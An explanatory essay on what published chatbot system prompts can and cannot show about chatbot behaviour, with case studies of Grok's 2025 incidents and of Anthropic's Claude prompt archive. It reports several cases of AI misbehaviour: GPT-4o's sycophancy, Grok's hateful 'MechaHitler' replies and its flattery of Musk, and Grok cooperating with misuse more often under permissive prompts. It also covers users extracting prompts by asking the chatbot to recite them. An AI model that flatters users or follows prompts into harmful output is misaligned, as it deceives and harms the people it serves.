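# Published system prompts as evidence about why a chatbot behaved as it did

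## What is a system prompt, and what must be shown before it can be blamed?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before a user's messages to direct a chatbot. Users normally do not see it. It is written in ordinary prose, is sometimes thousands of words long, and covers things like the chatbot's name, today's date, when to search the web and which requests to refuse. Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chatbot apps since August 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an incident that the company blamed on an edit to the prompt.

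People now use published system prompts as evidence of why a chatbot behaved as it did. When a chatbot writes something strange or offensive, someone finds a line in its prompt that looks responsible and concludes that the line caused the response. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on several facts that the prompt alone doesn't show. Identifying those facts requires some understanding of how a chatbot produces an answer.

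Published system prompts are mundane. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is the German page for a model released that September. The prompt on it opens with product information, in case a user asks which model is answering, and then gives rules of conduct. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared this prompt with its predecessor and found a long new passage against reproducing lyrics and a rule against the words "genuinely" and "honestly".

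Rules in a system prompt outrank the user's wishes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a model that should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi because its system prompt forbids copyrighted content. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it gives every instruction an authority level, and that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Companies train models to follow this ranking, but models sometimes fail to.

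### How software assembles the context for one reply

Suppose Dana opens a chatbot app and types, "Is the Elm Street library still closing?" The model reads much more than her question before it answers. Everything it reads is called the context, which software puts together for each reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), clearly explains this process for Codex, a programming assistant. The details differ for a chat app, but the general order of steps should be the same.

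The app first chooses which model will answer (engineers call this routing) and fetches a system prompt template, a text with slots, or template variables, that software fills in when a conversation starts. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a slot near its end for the current date and time. Without the date, a model whose knowledge stops in June 2026 would have little basis for interpreting Dana's "still".

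The model also receives tool descriptions, which list the functions it can call, such as web search, and explain how to use them. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a manual page for outside developers, shows that what a developer thinks of as "the system prompt" is one part of a larger template that Anthropic wrote and its software fills in. The template contains, in order, a general sentence about tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration.

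A consumer app also adds blocks of text to the system prompt for its features. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1 could recount rules for ending an abusive conversation, although the published prompt no longer mentioned any. When he asked about them, the model's answer was that they came from blocks that vary with the features in use and follow the "core prompt", Anthropic's name for the main part of Claude's system prompt. That answer is weaker evidence than a file containing the blocks would be.

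Then the app adds what it has stored about Dana. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory in Claude is on by default for free, Pro and Max accounts, so many people have it without having chosen it. Suppose Dana's memory holds a note that she lives in a town called Harwick. The app then adds any earlier messages from the same chat, and finally her question.

When the model now runs, its first output may be a tool request rather than an answer, in this case a request to search for the Elm Street library in Harwick. The app performs the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. Dana's context now contains a newspaper article and an angry forum post from the search, along with the company's instructions. A classifier, which is a separate model or filter that screens text, may still check the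 reply and block or change it before she sees it.

Suppose the reply gets the closing date right and then adds a sneer about the town council. The sneer could have come from a line in the system prompt that invites dry humor, the forum post, a joke Dana made three messages earlier, or a tendency the model learned in training. Of these, the published prompt would show only the line about humor, so a reader with nothing else to look at would probably blame that line.

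The context also changes within a chat. Codex resends the whole history with each new message, so the text grows, and once it passes a set length the software replaces it with a shorter version. If a setting changes partway through, Codex inserts a message about the change. The fortieth answer in a conversation is therefore based on a rather different text from the first, even if nobody has changed the system prompt.

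### Weights and configuration

Everything Dana's app added is outside the model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds to a given context. Configuration is everything the operator can change without retraining the model: prompts, tools, filters, and the choice of model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how training shapes a model's weights. The company trains a base model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write answers to prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting tendency is spread over a vast number of weights, so it contains no sentence such as "flatter the user" that anyone could read and delete, as they could with a line in a system prompt.

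The same document shows how differently the two behave when something goes wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of those changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which by its account quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Even this was a configuration change, because it put older weights back in service without altering the faulty ones.

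If OpenAI had been publishing its prompts at the time, a reader would have found an edit made when the trouble was at its worst and might easily have concluded that the prompt had caused it. But a company can patch a training fault by editing the prompt, so an edit made after an incident shows where the company could act fastest but not where the fault lay.

The effects of prompts and weights are also hard to separate in ordinary cases. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Drew Breunig (2026) reads the rule against "honestly" as a "hot fix" for a habit that was either hard to train out of the model or reported too late. This is a guess, but a sensible one, and it implies that a rule against a behavior is often a sign that the weights already make the behavior likely. If the behavior appears anyway, training may have caused it and the prompt failed to stop it.

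A configuration fault can disappear overnight or return, and a user may be able to avoid it by turning off search or memory. A fault in the weights, however, tends to appear in every product built on the model. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for inherent traits of the model, and so misjudge what it can do.

A journalist's interest is different because a prompt line is a written decision, so they can ask who wrote and approved it, whereas a trained tendency may be something no one at the company intended. The operator can also replace the line within minutes, possibly before the story runs, so the date, time and product are part of the evidence.

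For a regulator, whether the prompt or the model caused the behavior matters mostly because it affects the remedy. An order to delete a sentence from the prompt is easy to obey but leaves any underlying tendency in the model, while retraining is slow and its results are harder to check. More than one firm may also be responsible. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the model's maker, the app's developer and the user each control different components and typically see only their own.

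### Why an app and an API give different answers

Companies sell access to the same models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a developer's software send text to the model without the chat app. The developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out. Anthropic says in *System prompts* that updates to its app prompts do not apply to its API. If a developer sent Dana's question through the API with nothing added, the model would have no note about Harwick and no search results, and it would probably ask which Elm Street she meant.

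The API does not always give access to a bare model either. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without supplying the date, and it answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave him the date in French. Something upstream of his prompt was evidently supplying the date. Similarly, Codex's code is public, but its context begins with a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls.

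Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that outside researchers still mostly work through the API because it is cheaper and easier to run at scale, although it is not what chatbot users encounter. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, adds that researchers can imitate some of an app's settings through the API but cannot fully replicate them, partly because companies do not document them all.

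Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot apps with their APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions from nine standard tests to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, running each question five times through the app and five times through the closest matching API. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the gap was far larger on some tests. One test presents a personal dispute in two versions, with the blame reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times; a higher score means less flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 through the API and 44.2 in the app. The researchers had switched off memory throughout, and tools for ChatGPT and Claude, so neither memory nor tools can account for the drop.

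Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to the API requests. This made the API's answers less consistent from run to run, about as inconsistent as the app's. But the accuracy gap barely changed, with its average size, ignoring direction, going from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five models tested. This doesn't show that system prompts hardly matter, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the app and API were running the same weights. The experiment does count against pasting a published prompt into the API and treating its answers as the app's.

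### Four conditions for blaming a published prompt

A published prompt explains an incident only if all of the following hold:

1. The published text matches the production prompt, the text that the live product actually sends to the model.
2. That text was in force in the conversation at issue, on that date and in that product.
3. The text made the behavior more likely.
4. No unpublished component explains the behavior as well or better.

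A published prompt may differ from the one used in a particular conversation, even when the publisher is candid. Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. If Dana had been using Claude, her conversation would have used an unpublished version because it included a web search.

Timing can also rule out a text as the cause. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explains why many users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, found that it was getting worse in the spring of 2026. One cause was a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Anthropic added the line on April 16 and removed it on April 20, so it cannot have caused a bad answer on April 10, even if it seems to explain that answer well.

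Testing whether a line in a system prompt made the behavior more likely requires comparing many runs with the line to many without it, with everything else kept the same. A single reply is weak evidence because models give varying answers to the same input. Let *p₁* be the share of runs that show the behavior with the line, and *p₀* the share without it. For the line to have made the behavior more likely, *p₁* must be greater than *p₀*, and the size of the difference matters too. If the shares were 20 percent and 4 percent, then (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁*, or about four in five, of the bad replies given with the line would not have occurred without it, provided that the line never prevents a bad reply that would otherwise have occurred.

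Anthropic found the cause in roughly this way, by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). In one evaluation, the length cap lowered performance by 3 percent, though weeks of earlier testing had shown no problem. I doubt that anyone reading the prompt for suspicious lines would have picked out a request for brevity.

 

The hardest condition to meet is that there is no rival explanation, as the Claude Code case shows. The length cap was only one of three causes. Anthropic had also reduced how much the model reasons by default before answering, and a caching bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. Neither change would appear in any prompt file. The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like one vague decline. Even with full access to its own systems, Anthropic needed more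 than a week to find the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

Neumann and Singh give a general reason to expect such trouble, which is that components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another. They borrow the image of a blended soup, in which a cook can taste that something is off but cannot tell which ingredient is responsible. Anthropic's length cap, for example, did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". An outsider cannot list every component, let alone every combination, so the condition requires a comparison with plausible rival explanations, not proof that none exists.

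When a condition fails, the published prompt no longer explains the answer, but the company is still part of the explanation. If the published and production prompts differ, the production prompt, which the company also wrote, may still be to blame. The company's records of what it sent to the model could show whether the two matched and which was in force. Finding out how the prompt affected the answer would still take an experiment on the same weights, with the rest of the context in place.

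## What has xAI published, and did it match what Grok was running?

xAI has published more of its chatbot's instructions than most of its rivals, and it has also had more public trouble with them. Three times in 2025 the company traced bad behavior by Grok to words in its prompt. After the second incident it opened a public archive of prompts and promised to keep it current. The third incident, in July, is the best available test of whether the archive matched the live product, because the company then quoted lines from Grok's working instructions that the archive had never contained.

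Grok comes in several products, including a private chat assistant on grok.com and in mobile apps. Another is a bot on X, Musk's social network, that replies publicly when somebody tags @grok in a post. The May and July incidents both involved the bot.

### February 2025: users find a line

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed a new rule in the chatbot's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the rule was real. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said in a separate post that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change once people pointed it out.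 Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part, and that the episode showed the system was working because xAI was "keeping the prompts open".

"Open" had a looser meaning then than it did three months later. xAI had no public archive of prompts, but it let Grok repeat its instructions to anyone who asked. Babuschkin wrote that "we do not protect our system prompts", explaining that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. He later deleted the post, but Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves it.

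xAI's prompt archive didn't exist yet in February, so users had a recitation, which is a model's own output of what is supposedly its system prompt. That would be doubtful evidence by itself, but Babuschkin's confirmation made it solid, because he could check the real text and had no reason to invent an embarrassing line. The rule also describes the misbehavior almost exactly, so it is fairly clear how one led to the other. Of xAI's three incidents, this is the one where the prompt best explains the behavior.

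Babuschkin did not say when the rule was added or which products used it, and he did not release the rest of the prompt. These omissions hardly matter for a rule this blunt, but they would matter a good deal if the behavior had been vaguer.

### May 2025: an edit without a text

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, the Grok bot on X spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered, then brought up attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who tried to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary and got a discussion of a South African anti-apartheid song.

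The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. Late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI posted an explanation. It said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies.

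As evidence, this is almost the reverse of February. xAI gave the product, the date and the time to the quarter hour, which would let anyone check whether a particular reply came after the edit. But it did not quote the modification or name the topic. The wording that circulated came from Grok's replies to users who asked about its instructions, and xAI confirmed that a change had occurred without confirming that wording. The wording may be accurate, but by Wednesday afternoon X was full of posts about Grok and South Africa. Grok reads posts on X before answering, so it could have picked up part of its explanation there.

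It is also uncertain where in the context the instruction sat. One suggestion, still unconfirmed, was that it came through a peripheral tool rather than the main prompt. A tool that gathers the post and its thread for the bot could add text of its own, and an instruction placed there would reach the model with every post, whatever its topic. That fits the baseball answers, but a line in the main prompt would fit them just as well, and xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" could cover either. The possibility matters because a company could publish its main prompt faithfully without revealing an instruction added by a tool.

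### The archive on GitHub

xAI's remedy was to publish. According to The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the company said that it would put Grok's system prompts on GitHub from now on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also records a promise to update them regularly. Few competitors offered anything similar. The Verge found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies to have made their prompts public.

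GitHub stores files together with their history. Each change is a "commit", which records the lines added or removed, with a name and a time. In principle, a reader can use these commits to recover what a file contained on any past date, which makes them a far better record than a collection of screenshots.

The first files appeared within a day or so of the explanation. A Chinese developer's post, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025; roughly, "the latest complete Grok system prompts"), reproduced them on May 16. They covered the chat assistant, its DeepSearch research mode, a feature on X called Grok Explain, and the X bot. The files are templates that can include or omit whole lines. For example, the chat assistant's template includes text about web search only if search is switched on. That file is named grok3_official0330_p1.j2. If "0330" is a date, which seems likely, xAI wrote the text about six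 weeks before the May incident and for a different product.

The archive grew over the following months. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, for Grok 3, for Grok Explain and for the bot. It also listed the prefixes that xAI inserts before a developer's instructions in its API. xAI deserves some credit for publishing these prefixes, because OpenAI hides its equivalent.

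xAI published the files under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them as long as they share their modified versions on the same terms. The license binds people who reuse the files, but it doesn't require xAI to make the published prompts match the ones Grok runs on.

The archive's history offers no direct evidence about the May change, because xAI created the archive after undoing it, too late to record either the edit or its reversal. In the comments under taubek's forum post *Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and grok bot on X*, one person guessed that xAI had sanitized the instructions before posting them, and another remarked that they contained very little about South Africa. But the published file would show no trace of the edit whether xAI had honestly restored its old prompt or removed the edit only from the published copy.

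To document the May incident, xAI would have had to release its internal history of the bot's prompt, including the 3:15 a.m. change and the later correction. The company probably has such a record, since it gave the time of the change so precisely.

### July 2025: the lines that were not there

The archive had its first serious test two months later. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on July 6, the company added several lines to the published prompts, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. The Verge also said that xAI might have made other changes that were not public.

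On Tuesday, July 8, the bot on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, reported that xAI took it offline for a time. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The explanation looked obvious to anyone reading the archive. The text had changed two days before the outburst, in a way that fit Grok's behavior, and had changed back on the day of the outburst. Fortune (2025) compared the new wording with the May version, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, and quoted a commentator who found the July text more aggressive. On July 10, Willison's best guess in *14 posts tagged “grok”* was that the lines on media bias and political incorrectness were the root of the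 problem. This was a reasonable inference, careful compared with others that week, and it used the archive as xAI had invited people to.

On July 12, the company's Grok account on X posted an explanation of the incident in which xAI blamed different words. xAI had run a series of experiments on the prompt and identified three "operative lines", though the experiments may or may not establish the cause. Willison searched the published history for the most striking line, about offending people who are politically correct, and found that it had never been there. In a note added to his July 10 post, he said that all the lines xAI blamed were missing from the prompts on GitHub.

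| Words in the line | Who blamed it | In the archive? | What it asks of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Willison, July 10 | Yes, from July 6 | To discount opinion in the press when analyzing current events |
| "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | Willison, July 10 | Yes, from July 6 to July 8 | To make such claims if they are well substantiated |
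| "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | xAI, July 12 | No | To be blunt, with no condition about evidence |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" | xAI, July 12 | No | To reflect the tone of the post it is answering |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | xAI, July 12 | No | To sound human and hold the reader's attention |

The two "politically" lines differ in meaning, though a hasty reader of the July 12 post could have confused them and taken the post as confirmation of the outsiders' theory. The published line requires Grok to support its claims, while the unpublished line concerns Grok's personality and its attitude to a group of people, and doesn't require what Grok says to be true. The other two unpublished lines fit the outsiders' theory even less, because they have no political content. According to xAI, they did harm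 by making the bot match the mood of a thread, even a hateful one.

xAI's July 12 post quotes three lines from the prompt, but the quotations are not quite a substitute for the file. One line does appear to be copied from a working file and not written for the public, since it contains the misspelling "dont". But the post later quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", and none of the three lines contains that phrase. It is probably a loose paraphrase of the line about tone, but it could also come from another version of the prompt.

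The dates help little in working out which lines caused the bad replies. The published lines started on Sunday evening, and xAI first observed the bad replies on Tuesday morning. That gap of a day and a half doesn't rule out the published lines, since it may have taken that long for users to provoke the behavior or for the company to notice it. The three lines that xAI blamed were never in the archive, so it doesn't show when they started, and they could have been in use for months or for hours.

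The archive was incomplete in either case. If the lines were old, the published prompt for the bot had been missing them since May, and something else must have changed in July to trigger the behavior. If they were new, xAI had changed the prompt of its most public product without publishing the change, less than two months after promising to publish. The outsiders' theory had another weakness, which became apparent only later. When xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, it seemed to admit that the line was to blame, but the list of causes it gave four days later didn't include it. The company may have suspected the line too and then changed its mind after testing, or it may have removed the line because of the outcry.

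None of this shows that the published lines were out of use or harmless. xAI did not deny that Grok had received them. The published text may have been only part of the production prompt, and xAI blamed Grok's behavior on text missing from the published version.

### Carelessness or concealment?

The innocent explanation is that someone at xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand and did it late or incompletely. Willison took this view, calling the manual process "clearly not adequate" and urging the company to update the archive automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A hand-kept copy of a frequently changed file will fall behind, as one would expect over a holiday weekend with a major update. The bot's instructions may also have been spread over several files or pieces of code, so someone copying "the prompt" in good faith could have missed some.

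xAI's conduct fits this explanation fairly well. It published the "politically incorrect" line itself, which caused it considerable embarrassment. If it had been tidying the prompts it published, that was the obvious line to leave out. Outsiders learned of the three missing lines only because xAI quoted them. If it had wanted to hide them, it could have blamed the line that the press had already blamed, and few people would have questioned that.

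The less innocent explanation is that the archive was for display, and that the live bot had blunter instructions which xAI preferred not to show. The strongest evidence for this is that the public saw an instruction to make well-substantiated claims but not the more embarrassing one to be unafraid of offending people. A delay in publishing doesn't fully explain the omission, because xAI did update the archive on July 6. If the three lines were already in use that Sunday, whoever made the update published some of Grok's current instructions and left out others.

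Concealment would have been risky, though, because xAI let Grok recite its own prompt. Any user might have gotten the bot to reveal the missing lines and compared them with the prompt on GitHub. But PolitiFact notes that the bot usually answers in under 450 characters. That makes it hard to recover a long prompt from it, so a line that appears only in the bot's instructions would be relatively safe from discovery.

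Carelessness seems the more likely explanation, mainly because xAI volunteered the lines. Which explanation is right matters more for judging the company than for interpreting the archive. A journalist who checked GitHub on July 9 would have reached the same conclusion either way and, if xAI's account is right, would have been wrong. After July, a line's presence in the archive was still fair evidence that Grok was receiving it, particularly if the line embarrassed the company, but a line's absence was very weak evidence that Grok wasn't receiving it.

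The archive did work properly at least once, in the same week. xAI announced that it had found two problems with Grok 4, its new model. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a viral meme about its own earlier outburst and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree with them. The company changed the prompts and published the changes, so anyone could follow the repair almost word by word. Willison linked to both commits on July 15. One added a sentence requiring Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis". The other added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, to which xAI later appended the words "even when asked".

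Readers still had to take xAI's word that the published fix was the one in use, but the new lines closely matched the announced problems. It may also be relevant that xAI had a fix to show, since publishing a fix takes less resolve than publishing a risky new instruction before anyone has complained about it. The archive itself had begun as part of a fix.

Outside assessors did not always notice that the published prompts differed from what Grok was running. In its November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI "regularly releases the full text of the system prompt" across its products. Four months earlier, xAI had quoted three sentences of Grok's instructions that it had never released. The same page also misdates the February 2025 incident to 2024. The institute was scoring companies on whether they publish their prompts, which doesn't show whether the published text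 is complete. xAI deserved credit on that measure, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable.

### The updates stop

xAI repeated its promise to publish its system prompts when it released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, but it did not update its public archive for at least five weeks afterward. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), a document dated September 19 that describes the model's training and test results, states that xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products on GitHub to give the public "greater visibility into the explicit instructions that Grok receives". On October 25, xAI's GitHub page still gave September 2 as the date of the archive's last update. Grok 4 Fast may have used prompts that were already there, but readers could not tell from the archive.

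xAI updated its published prompts again in mid-November, around the release of Grok 4.1. Users had noticed that the bot on X was praising Musk absurdly, arguing, for instance, that he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that the private chatbot was more restrained and conceded that LeBron James has the better physique. The reporter saw on GitHub that the update, made three days earlier, forbade "snarky one-liners", among other changes. That ban doesn't obviously explain the flattery, and after July a reader also had to allow for instructions to the bot that were not in the published file.

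xAI seems to have stopped updating the archive after November 18, 2025. On September 23, 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, a business name xAI now uses, still listed that as the date of the archive's last update. The page also showed 66 open issues and 27 open proposals from readers for changes. The company was still using GitHub for other projects, and had updated its coding agent, Grok Build, and the code behind X's "For You" feed as recently as September 10.

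The prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, describes a newer model that was already available in the company's consumer web and mobile apps. This model can run as several agents working together, and the card mentions that each subagent has its own instructions. The Grok 3 prompt published in May 2025 began by telling the model that it was Grok 3, so a similar prompt for a successor would need at least a new first line. The release of Grok 4.6 does not count against xAI, because the promise was about consumer products and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, states that the model would reach the consumer apps and X only later.

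The promise disappeared from xAI's documents at about the time the updates stopped. The September 2025 card had a section headed "Product Transparency", with the link to GitHub. Two months later, the corresponding part of xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covered only data and training. That card also reports that xAI ran its safety evaluations with "our production system prompt", so the results depend on a text that the card does not print or link to.

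On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) issued a formal policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, to comply with a California law on the transparency of advanced AI. The framework lists system prompts among the company's safeguards, as high-priority instructions that enforce its policy on refusing requests and tell its models not to deceive users. A separate passage on public transparency lists what xAI "may publish": reviews of its adherence to the framework, benchmark results, figures on its internal use of AI and surveys of its employees. The list does not include prompts. Elsewhere, the company claims that it "makes its model's operations transparent by placing them on publicly available platforms" such as X. That lets the public see the bot's output, as it could on July 8, but not the text the bot was given.

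Like the previous version, the current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026, lists system prompts as a safeguard but doesn't commit xAI to publishing them. Neither version repeats or withdraws xAI's May 2025 promise to do so.

In 2026 users discovered that xAI's Grok Build tool could upload the entire directory in which they ran it, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. xAI disabled the feature and also released the tool's whole codebase. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, presumes that it did so to regain trust. xAI had started the chatbot archive in much the same way in May 2025. It has been updating the newer release, but how long that release will stay current is unknown.

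The archive remains a date-stamped though incomplete source for incidents between May and November 2025. It offers only old text for Grok's later behavior in its consumer products, and a reader could easily mistake that text for the current prompt because the page's only warning is a date.

The halt came just as Grok was becoming more responsive to its system prompt. For the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI tested how often its models cooperated with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. Grok 4 did so in 16 percent of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20 percent and Grok 4.20 in 32 percent. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. The tests didn't use xAI's own system prompts, but a model that follows system prompts more closely will presumably follow xAI's more closely too.

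## What does Anthropic publish, and what does it say the text covers?

Anthropic's archive of Claude prompts has outlasted xAI's archive for Grok, with dated entries from July 2024 to at least November 2026. Anthropic also states limits on what the entries cover, while readers of xAI's archive had to discover such limits themselves. The most important limit, which Anthropic stated only in the fall of 2026, is that the published text does not apply to any chat with a current model that had web search turned on.

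### From one explanation to a page for each model

In March 2024, Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell publicly explained the Claude 3 system prompt in detail, but this was a one-off, and readers had no assurance of seeing the next version. Regular publication began that August, when Anthropic added the prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its documentation and promised to update them (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). SiliconANGLE wrote in *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* that no AI provider had done this before.

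All three entries were dated July 12, 2024, about six weeks before Willison's note. The archive therefore starts four months after Askell's explanation, so someone investigating an answer that Claude 3 gave in May 2024 would have to rely on that explanation instead.

In May 2026, Anthropic still kept the prompts on a single page and marked changes between versions in bold. On September 2, Willison noticed that the company had split that page into an index and a separate page for each model. The index no longer includes a note about bold type, so readers now have to find the changes themselves.

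A model's page can hold several entries, because Anthropic may edit a prompt months after the model's release. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian page for that model, has an entry from November 9. Anyone citing a prompt therefore needs the date of the conversation as well as the name of the model.

### The scope in Anthropic's own terms

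Anthropic has excluded the API from the start. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that Alex Albert, who announced the release notes for the company, said the updates would not apply to the API. The 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an instruction to behave as if "completely face blind" and never name a person from a photograph. Willison wondered whether the same models might be better with faces through the API, where that prompt does not apply.

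The current index page covers Claude's web interface, desktop apps and mobile apps. "Desktop apps" could mislead, because people can also use Claude Code, the programming assistant, and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, on the desktop. Willison notes with regret that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for either. The published text is consistent with this, since it places Claude in a "chat interface" and lists Claude Code and Cowork among the other products. The archive therefore didn't include the length cap that made Claude Code worse in April 2026.

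Anthropic now states that, for current models, the pages give only one version of the chat apps' core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including those with search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish there.

According to Anthropic's statement, the core prompt itself comes in several versions, so the prompt can differ between users in more than the unpublished blocks for tools and features that Willison had noticed in September. The company doesn't say how many versions there are or how they differ.

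Anthropic added the statement recently. It appears in a copy of the index page stored on November 29, 2026, but not in one stored on October 27. In the October copy, Anthropic wrote only that its apps use a system prompt "at the start of every conversation", which most people would take to mean a single prompt. The October copy's example of what a prompt does was also outdated. The example was making Claude provide code snippets in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 contain no such instruction. Anthropic replaced the example when it added the statement.

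The practice is probably older than the notice. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian page for Fable 5, includes a prompt dated June 9 in which Claude is told to suggest "enabling web search" when it is unsure of something recent. That instruction makes little sense unless search is off. But the Opus 4.7 prompt from April includes a rule to search again if the first results miss the target, which suits a chat with search on. Anthropic may have changed which version it published between April and June. If so, some of the apparent differences between the two prompts come from versions that existed side by side rather than from changes of policy.

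### Investigating a chat that had search on

Suppose a user with search turned on asks Claude Fable 5.1 who the finance minister is, and Claude names someone who left office in August. The chat used a different version of the core prompt from the published one, so the published text may not explain the error, although it seems to. In the published version, Anthropic tells Claude to answer questions about current officeholders with its latest information from before the end of June, to add that this may be outdated, and to point the user to web search. This passage is the most likely to differ in the version the chat used, since Claude has no reason to send the user elsewhere when it can search.

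The match with the published text would be even closer if Claude had also advised this user to turn on search. Checking the setting again would be sensible, because the user may be wrong about it.

Other lines are more likely to apply when search is on. It's hard to imagine Anthropic dropping its child safety rules for those chats, and most of the guidance on tone is probably common to every version. But this is a guess about each line, so for a chat with search on, the published text is best treated as a source of hypotheses. The absence of a line is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic has said that it doesn't publish the other versions. A reader therefore can't infer from the published one that Claude had no instruction on a subject.

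Even a chat with search off may not have used the published text, because the word "some" allows for exceptions. Anthropic doesn't say what distinguishes the exceptions.

The investigator also has to know which model answered, because it is not always the one the user picked. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), another Indonesian page, includes a passage for users who selected a Fable model but whose question the company's safeguards redirected to Opus 5. The Fable page is the wrong one to consult for those answers. According to a company blog post quoted on the Opus 5 page, these redirects happen in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

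### Song lyrics and blue hedgehogs

Dated prompts let readers compare versions, such as those for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The June 9 text for Fable 5 has no rule about song lyrics, and its only mention of fictional characters is a remark that Claude is happy to write about them.

The September 1 text for Fable 5.1 bans reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books and articles, even in part. Anthropic evidently anticipated workarounds, because the ban extends to a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Once Claude has refused a request, it must also refuse narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word.

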